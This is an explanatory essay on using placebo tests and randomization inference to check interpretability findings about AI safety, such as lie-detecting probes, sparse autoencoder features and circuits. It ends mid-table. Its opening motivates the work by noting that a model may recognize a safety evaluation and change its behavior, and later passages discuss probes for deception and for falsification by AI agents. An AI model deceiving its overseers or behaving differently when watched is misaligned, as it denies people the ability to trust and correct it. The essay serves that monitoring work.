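# Placebo and randomization tests for interpretability claims about AI safety

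## Interpretability claims about safety and how they can be spurious

Interpretability researchers study the insides of neural networks to find out what information the networks hold and how their internal computations produce their outputs. Much of this work now has a safety purpose. One reason, given in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is that a model may learn to recognize a safety evaluation and adjust its behavior, and its outputs alone will often fail to reveal this. Researchers have reported directions inside language models that signal deception, features that drive misconduct, and groups of components that carry out particular tasks.

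Some of these findings are spurious, meaning they seem to show what a network has learned but come from something else, such as chance, the input text, or the flexibility of the method. Statisticians in medicine and economics have long had checks for this. A placebo test repeats an analysis where there should be no effect, to check whether one still appears. Randomization inference compares a result with those obtained by randomly reassigning the treatments or labels many times. Both methods also apply to neural networks, where experimenters can scramble weights, labels and concepts at will.

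### The tools, and a probe for lying

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the layer before. The model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, typically thousands for each token at each layer. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same from one input to the next. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total, so the activations at layer 20 are the token's original numbers plus everything the first twenty layers added.

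Suppose a team wants to know when such a model is lying. It instructs the model to be honest in half of a set of conversations and deceptive in the other half, asks where various cities are, and records the activations while the model answers. (One of the eight earlier truth and deception probes that *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) re-examines follows roughly this recipe.) The team then trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. A linear probe gives each conversation x the score

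s(x) = w · h(x) + b,

where h(x) is the list of activations at a chosen layer, w holds one coefficient per activation, and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b so that lies score high and honest answers low. The language model itself stays frozen, as it does in *Telling FIBS* (2026), where six layers each get a linear probe of their own. Say the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on new conversations. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is guessing. The team reports that it has found a lie detector.

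Four other tools could have led to a similar report. A saliency map colors each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, by how strongly a small change there would alter the output. Applied to the lie probe, it would highlight the words that raise the score most, but it would not show how the network gets from those words to the score.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model trained without labels to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary: h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction and nearly all the z's are zero for any given token. Researchers or another language model then name a feature based on the texts on which it is active. For example, they might name a feature "deception" if it is active on invented alibis.

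Researchers use a steering vector to change a network while it runs. They might take the average activations from honest answers, subtract the average from deceptive ones, and add a multiple of the result to the activations at one layer. If the model then answers more truthfully, the vector has changed its behavior.

A circuit is a set of network components, and the connections between them, that together produce a behavior. Researchers find circuits by switching components off (ablation), or by copying activations from the model's run on one input into its run on another (patching), and seeing how the output changes.

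### Five claims of increasing strength

"The probe detects lying" can mean at least five different things, and evidence for one of them is seldom evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that someone with access to the activations can tell lies from honest answers better than by guessing. Good accuracy on held-out conversations is enough to support this claim, but poor accuracy does not refute it, because the information may be in a form that a linear probe cannot pick up. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from a weak probe that a network fails to encode a property.

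Claiming that training put the information there requires more evidence. In the example, every deceptive conversation begins with an instruction to deceive. A network with random weights would still turn different words into different activations, so a probe could sort the conversations by how the word "deceptive" affects the activations. Its accuracy would then be evidence about the prompts, not about anything the model had learned.

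A network can also encode information it doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that networks encode linguistic properties even when the main task doesn't require them. To claim that a model uses the information, researchers have to change it and check the effect on the output, for instance by removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the model lies less. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe this step using Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals. Their example is refusal, when a model declines harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, researchers can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer. If replacing those activations changes how often the model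 refuses, they can claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result is enough to claim that they have found the refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get past refusal).

The next property is specificity, which means that an effect comes from the named concept and not from any disturbance of similar size. A large enough push in an arbitrary direction may also change a model's answers. A probe can also track something closely correlated with the concept, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a clear example. Researchers often fit truth probes on conversations in which the task calls for a truthful answer. The true answer and the prescribed answer are then the same in every training example, so the data fit a probe for truth and a probe for "what I am supposed to answer" equally well. The two differ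 only when the task prescribes a lie, which is when people would want to use the probe.

Barez and colleagues propose scoring one aspect of specificity by dividing the size of an intervention's effect on the target behavior by the summed sizes of its effects on that behavior and a set of control behaviors. If removing a direction cuts lying by 30 points and shifts politeness, arithmetic and refusal by 10 points each, the score is 30/60, or 0.5. The score depends on which control behaviors are chosen, and it does not compare the direction with random directions.

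The strongest claim is that a monitor built on the finding will work in deployment. Even an excellent AUROC can be misleading here, because a working monitor must raise few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsification by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. With the alarm threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns triggered it, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsified runs. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. Suppose the rates at the 2% setting also held for whole conversations, and one conversation in 1,000 contained a lie. Out of 100,000 conversations, the monitor would flag about 57 of the 100 that contained lies, along with nearly 2,000 honest ones.

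These claims can be ranked by how much they promise, but a stronger claim does not always imply a weaker one. A monitor can succeed with information that the model never uses. Barez and colleagues defend probes for detection on this ground, arguing that a safety filter has to flag deceptive intent but does not have to explain it. However, a monitor that relies on something correlated with lying, such as the wording of an instruction, will work only as long as the correlation holds.

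Interpretability papers often make stronger claims than their evidence supports. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues used language models, with human oversight, to compare 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of cases, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method could support. The share falls to 47% if phrases like "the circuit", which may be mere convention, are not counted as overclaims. In 12.4% of cases, the gap spanned all of Pearl's causal hierarchy, from association to counterfactuals, typically where a paper went from a probe's accuracy to the claim that the model "encodes" something. Joshi and colleagues note that they measured language and that the figures are not evidence against the findings themselves.

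### The dead salmon

A well-known demonstration of a spurious finding comes from brain imaging. Functional MRI measures a signal related to blood oxygen in many thousands of small blocks of tissue, called voxels, and researchers look for voxels where the signal changes during a task. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person must have been feeling.

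They then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest, one voxel at a time. A voxel counted as active at p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a thousand tries. They also required at least three such voxels together. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant. Several formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimeters inside the brain cavity, and a smaller group was in the spinal column.

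The mistake was to run 8,064 tests and treat each as if it were the only one. The scanner worked properly, and the test was sound for any single voxel. But at one false alarm per thousand tests, about eight voxels should pass even in a fish with no brain activity. If the tests were independent, the chance of getting no false alarm would be roughly 1 in 3,000. Neighboring voxels also have correlated noise, partly because standard processing smooths the image, so false alarms tend to form clumps that look like brain regions.

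A multiple-comparison correction makes each test stricter to account for the number of tests. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by that number. To limit the chance of any false alarm across 8,064 voxels to 5%, it requires p < 0.000006 for each voxel. Bennett and colleagues used two less crude methods, one that limits the chance of any false alarm and one that limits the expected share of false alarms among the voxels reported. They found no active voxels with either method, even after relaxing the limit from 5% to 25%.

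Every major analysis package already offered such corrections. In the 2010 journal article that followed, Bennett and colleagues found that between 60% and 75% of the brain-imaging papers published in each of five journals in 2008 had used them. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 researchers had. The salmon study later won an Ig Nobel Prize, and *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, a Scientific American blog post, credits it with changing how the field thinks about corrections.

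### A random network and 300 film reviews

Several groups have since obtained plausible saliency maps, SAE features and circuits from neural networks with random weights. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) collect these cases in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* and add a minimal one. They used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with random weights and no training. They gave it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, labeled as positive or negative in sentiment. At each layer, they averaged the activations over all the tokens in a sentence, giving one list of numbers per sentence. Then they ran two routine analyses.

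One was a search for correlations between the sentiment label and the principal components of the activations. Principal component analysis re-expresses activations as components, ordered by how much the data vary along each. Méloux and colleagues checked components in every layer, and several correlated with the label at p < 0.05. This repeats the salmon study's error of running many tests without correcting for their number. At that threshold, one test in twenty passes by chance, and with 300 sentences a correlation of only about 0.11 is enough. Testing ten components in each of twelve layers, for example, would give six "significant" results on average from pure noise. A multiple-comparison correction removes such findings. For those 120 tests, the Bonferroni correction would require a correlation of about 0.2.

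For the other analysis, they trained a simple probe on each layer and used cross-validation to measure its accuracy on held-out sentences. Accuracy was above chance, and a statistical correction does not help here because the result is not due to luck. A random network still assigns each word its own arbitrary list of numbers. Random layers scramble those lists without erasing them, and averaging over a sentence gives a rough count of its words. Sentences with "awful" in them tend to be negative, and the probe learns which averages go with which label. Méloux and colleagues explain a related result on parts of speech similarly, saying that much of the information is available from the word representations at the input and survives a pass through random layers. With ten times as many sentences, the lucky correlations would shrink, but the probe would, if anything, become more accurate.

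The weakest claim on the ladder, that information about sentiment is present in the activations, is true of random BERT. The probe's accuracy is good evidence against the null hypothesis (the statement under test that the claimed effect or structure is absent) that the activations contain no such information. But it doesn't show that the network has learned to represent sentiment. That claim needs a different null hypothesis, that the trained network's activations are no more informative than those of an untrained copy, which Méloux and colleagues test against 100 random reinitializations. Similarly, we can't tell whether the lie probe's AUROC of 0.98 reflects something the model learned until someone runs the same procedure on the same model with random weights.

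## How causal inference rules out spurious findings

The two spurious results from random BERT had different causes. The correlations arose by luck, while the probe's accuracy came from the words in the reviews. Causal inference, the part of statistics that studies whether one thing affects another, has a method for checking for each problem. Randomization inference measures how often luck alone would produce a result as strong as the one observed. Researchers use placebo tests mainly to look for bias, an error that persists however much data they collect.

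### Eight cups of tea

In 1935 the statistician Ronald Fisher described an experiment on a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. An anthology later reprinted his account as *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956). The experimenter prepares four cups of each kind and serves all eight in random order. The woman knows there are four of each and has to pick out the four that had the milk poured first.

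The null hypothesis is that the order of pouring does not affect her choices. There are 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways to pick four cups one after another. Each set of four can be picked in 24 orders, so there are 70 distinct sets, and only one is right. Someone with no ability would therefore have a 1 in 70 chance of a perfect score. The p-value is the chance, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as strong as the one observed, so the p-value of a perfect score is 1/70, or about 0.014.

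Suppose she finds only three of the four. She could do this in 16 ways, because there are four choices for the cup she misses and four for the cup she wrongly picks. The p-value also has to count the one way of doing better, so it is 17/70, or 0.24. Fisher included better results because a result could otherwise pass as significant merely for being rare, even if guessers often did better.

The number of cups limits how strong the evidence can be. With six cups there are 20 possible sets, so even a perfect score gives p = 0.05. With twelve cups there are 924, and 37 of those contain at most one wrong cup, so she could make one mistake and still reach p = 0.04.

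The cups will also differ in ways nobody intended, such as thickness, temperature and the strength of the tea. Fisher argued that the experimenter doesn't have to remove these differences. Suppose they make the woman certain to pick cups 1, 4, 6 and 7 whatever the order of pouring. If the experimenter chose at random which four cups got the milk first, the chance that they were cups 1, 4, 6 and 7 is still 1 in 70. The calculation needs no assumptions about the cups or the taster, only that the assignment was random.

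A randomization test fails if something else varies along with the treatment. In Fisher's tea-tasting example, the experimenter puts sugar in all the milk-first cups and in none of the others. Anyone can then sort the cups into two groups by sweetness and only has to guess which group had the milk poured first. A taster who can't detect the order of pouring therefore gets a perfect score 35 times in 70.

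### The sharp null hypothesis and exchangeability

The same reasoning applies to measured outcomes. Suppose a lottery gives four of eight pupils extra tutoring. The tutored pupils later score 78, 74, 71 and 66 on a test, and the others score 69, 63, 60 and 58. The test statistic is the single number that measures how strong the finding looks. Here it is the difference between the two groups' average scores, 9.75 points.

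To get a p-value, we need to know what the difference would have been if the lottery had picked other pupils. Ordinarily we can't know this, because we didn't see how the tutored pupils would have done without tutoring. But under the sharp null hypothesis, the treatment affected no one, so every pupil would have had the same score either way. We can then go through all 70 possible lotteries and recompute the difference for each. Only the real lottery and the one that picks the four highest scorers give a difference of 9.75 points or more, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) describes this method, which is called randomization inference.

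Critics have long objected that the sharp null hypothesis is too narrow to be of interest. In 1935 the statistician Jerzy Neyman called it "uninteresting and academic", as quoted in *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021). A school, for example, may want to know whether tutoring helps on average. If tutoring helped half the pupils and harmed the other half equally, the average effect would be zero but the sharp null hypothesis would be false. Assuming only that the average effect is zero also doesn't determine the missing scores, so the exact calculation is no longer possible.

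There are two good replies. *Beyond the Sharp Null* (2017) proves that, for many common test statistics, rejecting "no effect on anyone" in one direction also rejects every pattern of effects in which nobody benefited. The tutoring result therefore counts equally against the hypothesis that tutoring harmed some pupils and helped none. The other reply is to divide the difference by its estimated standard error. With a suitable estimate, the test stays exact for the sharp null hypothesis and, in large samples, becomes approximately correct for the average effect.

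Randomization inference also depends on exchangeability, the condition that, if the null hypothesis is true, the real case and its random alternatives are equally likely arrangements. If all 70 lotteries were equally likely, the real one had at most a 5% chance of landing among the top 5% of results. This guarantee holds for any test statistic and any sample size, even if the scores don't follow a bell curve. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, call a general form of the condition the "randomization hypothesis" and warn that when it fails, the rate of false alarms can be wrong even in very large samples.

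Without a lottery, researchers have to assume the exchangeability that a lottery would create by design. Ritzwoller and colleagues give the example of economists who measure how each household's finances changed after a new policy. To test whether the average change is zero, the economists can randomly flip the signs of the changes, turning gains into losses and vice versa. But the test is exact only if a gain and a loss of the same size are equally likely under the null hypothesis.

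Researchers also have to shuffle the units that were actually assigned. Suppose the eight pupils came from two classes of four, and the lottery picked a class. The lottery had only two possible outcomes, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.5. Shuffling individual pupils would still give 0.029, but that number would be wrong, because a better teacher in one class could explain the whole difference. The sugared tea example has the same flaw, because its eight cups behave like two.

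### How many random draws a test needs

With 40 pupils, 20 of them tutored, there are about 138 billion possible lotteries. Researchers instead draw some number B of them at random and count how many, b, give a test statistic at least as large as the real one. The Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

The added ones count the real result. If the null hypothesis is true, the real value is one of B + 1 values, and every ordering of them is equally likely. The chance that it ranks first is therefore 1/(B + 1), the chance that it ranks first or second is 2/(B + 1), and so on. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives an equivalent method, which adds the real arrangement to the random ones and then takes the share of all arrangements whose values are at least as large as the real value.

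With 20 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, however strong the finding. The real result reaches it only by beating all 20 draws. If one draw matches or beats the real result, the p-value is 2/21, or 0.095.

Many researchers report b/B instead, which can be zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this raises the false-alarm rate. With 20 draws, b/B is 0.05 or less whenever b is 0 or 1. Under a true null hypothesis this happens 2 times in 21, so a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has a real rate of 9.5%. The error matters most when there are many tests. In a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 draws for each, pure noise would produce about 30 p-values of exactly zero, which would stay zero after any multiple-comparison correction.

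Correcting for multiple tests also raises the number of draws needed. The 100 random reinitializations that Méloux and colleagues used allow a p-value as low as 1/101, or 0.0099, which is low enough for one test. Passing a Bonferroni correction for 120 tests requires p ≤ 0.05/120, and therefore at least 2,399 draws. For the salmon's 8,064 voxels, the same correction would require more than 161,000 draws.

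### Three kinds of placebo test

A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for a finding, but the researchers' own explanation may still be wrong. In drug trials, a placebo is a pill with no active ingredient, but social scientists use the term more broadly. In *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe define a placebo test as a check for an association that should be absent if the researchers' assumptions hold but might appear if those assumptions fail. In seven leading political science journals, they found no articles that mentioned placebo tests before 2009 and more than 50 in 2021 alone.

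Eggers and colleagues sort the tests by which part of the original analysis changes: the treatment, the outcome or the population. They illustrate all three with Peisakhin and Rozenas's 2018 study of Russian television in Ukraine. Before Ukraine's 2014 election, transmitters in southwest Russia broadcast pro-Russian news across the border. Precincts with a stronger signal voted more for pro-Russian parties, even after adjustment for distance from Russia and for differences between districts. But these precincts might have voted that way anyway, perhaps because someone had placed the transmitters where sympathetic viewers lived.

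For a placebo treatment, Peisakhin and Rozenas replaced the news signal with the signal for Russian sports channels. A good sports signal was not associated with pro-Russian votes, though it should have been if places with good reception were simply more pro-Russian.

For a placebo outcome, they replaced the vote with facts about the precinct from before the broadcasts, such as its share of Russian speakers, which the broadcasts could not have affected. If the signal was stronger where more people already spoke Russian, despite the adjustments, the comparison was unfair from the start.

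For a placebo population, they turned to Ukrainians with satellite television, who did not depend on the transmitters. If the signal predicted the votes of people who weren't using it, something other than the broadcasts would have to be responsible. Among satellite owners, the two were unrelated. (Rough counterparts in interpretability are a fake concept, a behavior the feature should not affect, and an untrained network.)

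Epidemiologists call such tests negative controls. An epidemiologist who finds that vaccinated people die less often during the flu season could repeat the comparison in summer, when little flu circulates. If the vaccinated also die less often in summer, part of the winter difference probably reflects who chooses to get vaccinated. Eggers and colleagues also cite a 2008 study in which Cohen-Cole and Fletcher applied a standard method for detecting social influence to acne, headaches and height, which friends can hardly pass on to each other. All three seemed to spread among friends, so similar results from this method for other traits are weak evidence of social influence.

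### What the placebo must share with the real analysis

Any estimate is the sum of three parts:

estimate = true effect + bias + sampling error.

The placebo estimate has the same three parts. A placebo test of bias removes the true effect and keeps the bias, which requires two assumptions beyond those of the original study.

The no-effect assumption is that the placebo has no effect on the outcome. This assumption is safe for the share of Russian speakers before the broadcasts, but less safe for sports channels, because research elsewhere has found that sports can affect politics. Eggers and colleagues give a harder case, a study of how US assault weapons affected gun murders in Mexico that used accidents and suicides as placebo outcomes. A change in the supply of guns could also change the number of suicides, in which case the placebo test would fail even if the main analysis were sound.

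The second assumption is that the placebo analysis is biased if and only if the real one is, though the amount of bias may differ. Satellite owners, for example, may be richer and more mobile than other viewers. If living in a region with a good signal is correlated with pro-Russian views only among people who have not moved, the placebo test on satellite owners could pass even though the main comparison was badly biased.

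These two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. The more a placebo differs from the real treatment, the more likely it is to have no effect, but the less likely it is to keep the same flaws. Eggers and colleagues recommend changing the treatment just enough to remove the effect.

A placebo treatment can also appear to have an effect because it is correlated with the real treatment. Hills block both news and sports signals, so precincts with good sports reception tend to have good news reception too. If the news changed votes, sports reception would then predict votes without influencing them. Eggers and colleagues therefore advise controlling for the real treatment when testing a placebo treatment, which several of the studies they reviewed did not do.

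Some placebo tests cannot detect the flaw that matters most. Suppose a scholarship goes to everyone who scores at least 60, and economists compare outcomes for students just above and just below that mark. The main worry is that students or their teachers push scores of 59 up to 60. Economists often repeat the comparison at fake cutoffs, such as 50 or 70, and find no jump. Nobody has a reason to push scores up to 50, so these tests would pass whether or not scores were manipulated at 60. Fake cutoffs can still show whether the estimation method tends to find jumps in smooth data, but this takes many cutoffs, not a handful.

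Researchers could adjust for the share of Russian speakers instead of testing for a difference in it, and adjusting is often better if the variable is a likely source of bias. But once they have adjusted for everything they measured, they have no variables left with which to check for bias from what they didn't measure. A variable that has no influence on the vote is useless for adjustment, but it can still be a good placebo outcome if it is correlated with an unmeasured trait that does influence the vote.

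### How much a pass is worth

Placebo tests make mistakes in both directions. Let p₀ be the false-alarm rate, the chance that the test fails when the design is sound. Let p₁ be its power, here the chance that the test fails when the design has the flaw in question. In general, power is the probability that a test detects a problem or an effect that is really there. If researchers run n tests and x of them fail, Eggers and colleagues use Bayes' rule to update the odds that the design is sound:

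odds after = odds before × [p₀ˣ (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ˣ] / [p₁ˣ (1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ˣ].

For a single pass, the multiplier is (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁). With a false-alarm rate (p₀) of 5%, it is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 when power (p₁) is 80% and 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, when power is 10%. The table starts from even odds (a 50% chance) that the design is sound.

| Power | A pass multiplies the odds by | Chance the design is sound after a pass | A failure multiplies the odds by |
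|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.75 | 83% | 0.06 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 66% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 51% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 |

In the last row, the power equals the false-alarm rate, so the result is worthless. This happens when the placebo doesn't inherit the flaw.

Many weak tests are a poor substitute for one strong test. It would take 29 independent passes at 10% power to match one pass at 80%, and tests on the same data are seldom independent. The formula also applies to mixed results. If three independent tests each have 80% power, two passes and one failure multiply the odds by 4.75 × 4.75 × 0.0625, or about 1.4, which changes them little.

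How likely each explanation was beforehand also matters. Eggers and colleagues describe an experiment that assigns treatments by coin flip and ends up with slightly unbalanced groups. Bad luck is the better explanation, even though a weighted coin would make the imbalance more likely, because it seems to be practically impossible to weight a coin so that its flips are unfair.

They offer the formula mainly as a way of thinking, because the power of a placebo test is usually unknown. Power depends on the size of the flaw the test is meant to detect, and social scientists rarely have a second case like Ukraine where that size is known. Where researchers can build such a case, they can use it as a positive control, a case where the effect is known to be present, to measure the test's power. If the test misses a bias they planted, passing it elsewhere is only weak evidence that a study is unbiased.

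### Shark attacks and the 1916 election

Placebo tests can also show that a study has underestimated the role of luck. In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels later argued that voters along the shore punished President Woodrow Wilson for the attacks. They estimated that he lost about 3 percentage points of the vote in four beach counties compared with the rest of the state, with a p-value of about .01.

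That p-value treats each county as an independent observation. But neighboring coastal counties share industries, newspapers and grievances, so they may swing together for reasons unrelated to sharks. To see how often this happens, Fowler and Hall (2017) ran a similar comparison in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, using 20 coastal states and presidential elections from 1876 to 2012. They excluded every case with a fatal shark attack in the current or previous election cycle, leaving 593 placebo elections, each in one state and one year.

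If the original method were reliable, about 30 of these placebo elections (5%) should have shown a significant difference between coastal and inland counties. Instead, 161 (27%) did, and 15% had p-values below .01, where 1% should have. Fowler and Hall also ranked the original result against the placebo elections. The difference was at least as large as New Jersey's in 187 of them (32%), which raises the p-value from .01 to .32.

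Achen and Bartels (2018) reject the placebo itself in their reply, *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, saying it "would be better described as a well-known drug". The Gulf Coast of Texas differs from inland Texas in many ways, and New York City differs from upstate New York, so their votes sometimes diverge. In their view, this shows that many things affect elections, but not that shark attacks had no effect. They also object that the number of coastal counties varies from state to state, and that Fowler and Hall ignored the local politics of each election.

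Achen and Bartels are right that the placebo elections can't rule out an effect of the attacks. But coastal counties often diverge for other reasons, and the problem with the original p-value is that it assumes they would rarely do so as a group without the attacks. The stronger objection is that the placebo elections may not be exchangeable with the 1916 election. As Eggers and colleagues point out, the 27% is informative about New Jersey in 1916 only if coastal counties there were about as prone to swing together as in the placebo elections. If such swings became common only later in the century, the original p-value could be nearly right.

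The .32 also comes from comparing results produced by slightly different methods. The New Jersey analysis adjusted for counties with strong party machines, but the placebo analyses did not. When Fowler and Hall dropped this adjustment, the New Jersey estimate fell from 3.2 points to 2.3. More placebo elections must exceed 2.3 points than 3.2, so leaving the adjustment out of the comparison would make the original result look even less unusual. Researchers are still studying the case, and *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) covers sharks, tourism and the same election.

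### Placebo runs in synthetic control studies

When only one place received a treatment, economists routinely rank its estimated effect against placebo estimates. Suppose one state raises its tobacco tax and they want to know how much this reduced smoking. In the synthetic control method, they build a weighted average of other states' smoking rates that closely matched the treated state's rate before the tax. The gap between the two afterward is the estimated effect. For a placebo run, they pretend that one of the other states raised its tax and repeat the procedure. Doing this for every comparison state gives a set of gaps that the tax cannot have caused.

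With 19 comparison states, the treated state is one of 20, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/20. This is randomization inference with states as the units. Lei and Sudijono (2024), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, note that this kind of inference can guarantee its error rate even in small samples, where methods based on large-sample approximations are unreliable. But the guarantee requires the states to be exchangeable. Random assignment would justify that assumption, but states don't set their tobacco taxes at random.

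Even if the tax had no effect, some states would have larger gaps than others because their smoking rates are more erratic or because no mixture of other states resembles them. A graph of all the gaps can therefore make an erratic treated state look exceptional. The usual remedy is to divide each state's squared prediction error after the tax by its squared error before it, so that a state with a poor fit before the tax needs a larger error after it to stand out. *Placebo Tests for Synthetic Controls* reports that this ratio reduces the problem but does not remove it. The false-alarm rate can still be wrong, partly because the weights are estimates. Placebo cases therefore need to have no effect and be about as noisy as the real case.

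### When "not significant" is weak evidence

Most researchers consider a placebo test passed when its estimate is not significantly different from zero. Small or noisy studies therefore pass more easily than large, precise ones. Researchers who follow this rule also treat a failure to find bias as proof that there is none, although Fisher insisted that experiments can disprove a null hypothesis but never prove it.

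Hartman and Hidalgo (2018), in *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*, propose reversing the burden of proof, so that researchers start from the hypothesis that the design is invalid and need enough evidence to reject it. Researchers choose an equivalence range, within which differences are too small to matter, and the design passes if the data rule out a placebo effect outside that range.

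Suppose a bias of up to 2 percentage points would be harmless, and the placebo estimate is 1 point. If its standard error is 3 points, the estimate is far from significant, so the design passes the usual test. But the 90% confidence interval, which matches an equivalence test at the 5% level, runs from about −4 to 6 points. The data are compatible with a bias three times the permitted size, so the design fails the equivalence test. If the standard error is 0.5 points instead, the estimate is significantly different from zero and the design fails the usual test. The 90% interval then runs from 0.2 to 1.8 points, so the design passes the equivalence test, although it probably has a small, harmless bias.

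Eggers and colleagues call equivalence testing a reasonable response to a common misreading, but they don't think it is essential. An imprecise placebo test carries little information whichever hypothesis is the null, and readers who think about power will discount it anyway. They add that having to reject invalidity gives researchers a new incentive to hunt for significant results. A researcher who chooses the equivalence range after seeing the estimate can nearly always make it wide enough to pass. Equivalence testing still helps readers who don't work out the power themselves, because a small, noisy study no longer passes by default.

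The usual rule also creates an incentive problem, but in the opposite direction. Researchers normally want significant results, but in a placebo test of their own work they want insignificant ones. They can try several placebos and report only those that pass, a practice known as null-hacking. Dreber, Johannesson and Yang (2023), in *Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals*, looked for signs of null-hacking in 377 papers from 11 journals, using a preregistered plan. If every design were sound and every test reported, 5% of the placebo tests should be significant by chance, but the average share was 3.10%. For effects in the same direction as the main result, which are the most awkward for a researcher, the share was 1.29%, compared with an expected 2.5%.

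Some of the designs surely had flaws, which should have pushed these shares above the benchmarks, so the true shortfall is probably larger. We can't tell from the figures who did the selecting. Researchers may have hidden failed tests or dropped projects whose placebos failed, which is one of the purposes of the test, or journals may have rejected papers that reported failures. The effect on readers is much the same in each case. The median paper reported eight placebo tests. Eight independent tests of a sound design would produce at least one false alarm about a third of the time, yet researchers concluded in at least 99% of the papers that the placebo tests supported their design. If a paper would have reported a pass whether or not its design was sound, the multiplier in the Bayes formula is 1.

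Eggers and colleagues recommend registering placebo tests in advance. They also consider requiring the placebo analysis to copy the main one as closely as possible a safeguard, because it leaves researchers fewer choices to exploit.

Comparing the two results can also mislead, because one estimate can be significant and the other not without good evidence that they differ. Suppose the main estimate is 10 points and the placebo estimate is 5, each with a standard error of 4. The main result is significant and the placebo is not, so the study passes by the usual rule. But the difference between them is 5 points with a standard error of 5.7, which is far from significant. The data are compatible with a bias that accounts for the entire main result.

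The statistician Andrew Gelman discusses what to do with such numbers in *Placebo tests deserve a model, not just a glance* (2026), a blog post that takes its title and starting point from a post by Miha Gazvoda. He observes that biomedical researchers tend to subtract the placebo estimate from the main one, while economists tend to ignore a placebo estimate that isn't significant. In the example, subtracting gives 5 points with a standard error of 5.7, and ignoring the placebo leaves 10 points with a standard error of 4. Subtracting doubles the variance for no benefit if the placebo effect is really zero, but ignoring the placebo estimate discards a warning that the main estimate may be biased.

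Gelman and Gazvoda favor subtracting a fraction of the placebo estimate. With a fraction of one half, the example gives 7.5 points with a standard error of about 4.5. If an experiment has many pairs of real and placebo results, a statistical model can estimate the right fraction from how strongly the two are correlated. With a single pair, researchers have to rely on prior knowledge, and Gelman admits he has no good example of how to do that.

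A commenter on the post objected that this uses the placebo to correct the result rather than to test the design for flaws. The correction requires a new assumption, that the bias in the placebo carries over to the main result in a known proportion, and that assumption would itself need a placebo test.

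## Stating the claim and choosing what to compare it with

Interpretability researchers can create placebo cases, while social scientists have to find them. Nobody can rerun the 1916 US election without that summer's New Jersey shark attacks, but a team with a model's code can make a hundred untrained copies of the model. The hard part is choosing a comparison that could prove the claim wrong.

A test has eight steps: write down the claim, choose the test statistic, choose the null model, fix the number of random draws, add a positive control, register the rule for passing, run the analysis, and report the result. Researchers should complete the first six before anyone sees a result, because they could otherwise make any of those choices to suit the finding.

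### The claim and the test statistic

"The probe detects lying" is too vague to test. The team with the lie probe could instead claim that training made the model's activations separate instructed lies about cities from honest answers better than an untrained copy's activations do. The null hypothesis is then that the untrained copy's activations separate them just as well.

The test statistic should match the claim. AUROC on held-out conversations suits a claim about information, and the change in how often the model lies suits a claim about a steering vector. For a monitor, the share of lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate is better than AUROC.

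A statistic that looks sensible can still fail badly. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tried to determine whether a model had seen a benchmark's questions during training by checking whether a probe could tell them from similar questions the model had not seen. Because the two sets of questions also differ as texts, an obvious statistic is the probe's accuracy minus that of a control classifier that sees only surface features, such as length and wording. In simulations where the model had memorized nothing, this statistic gave false alarms 3% of the time when the control had 96 features and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. With more features to fit to the same few hundred examples, the control's accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, so less was subtracted from the probe's accuracy. Braun switched to a comparison between layers, in which the control's accuracy cancels out.

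### Matching the null model to the claim

A null model is a network or dataset built to lack the claimed structure while keeping everything else as similar as possible. A network with random weights is a placebo population, because it has learned nothing. A meaningless or irrelevant concept put through the same pipeline as the real one is a placebo treatment. A behavior that the concept should not affect is a placebo outcome. Shuffling the labels is randomization inference in the strict sense, with labels in place of treatments.

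| Claim | Compare the result with | The evidence fails if | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
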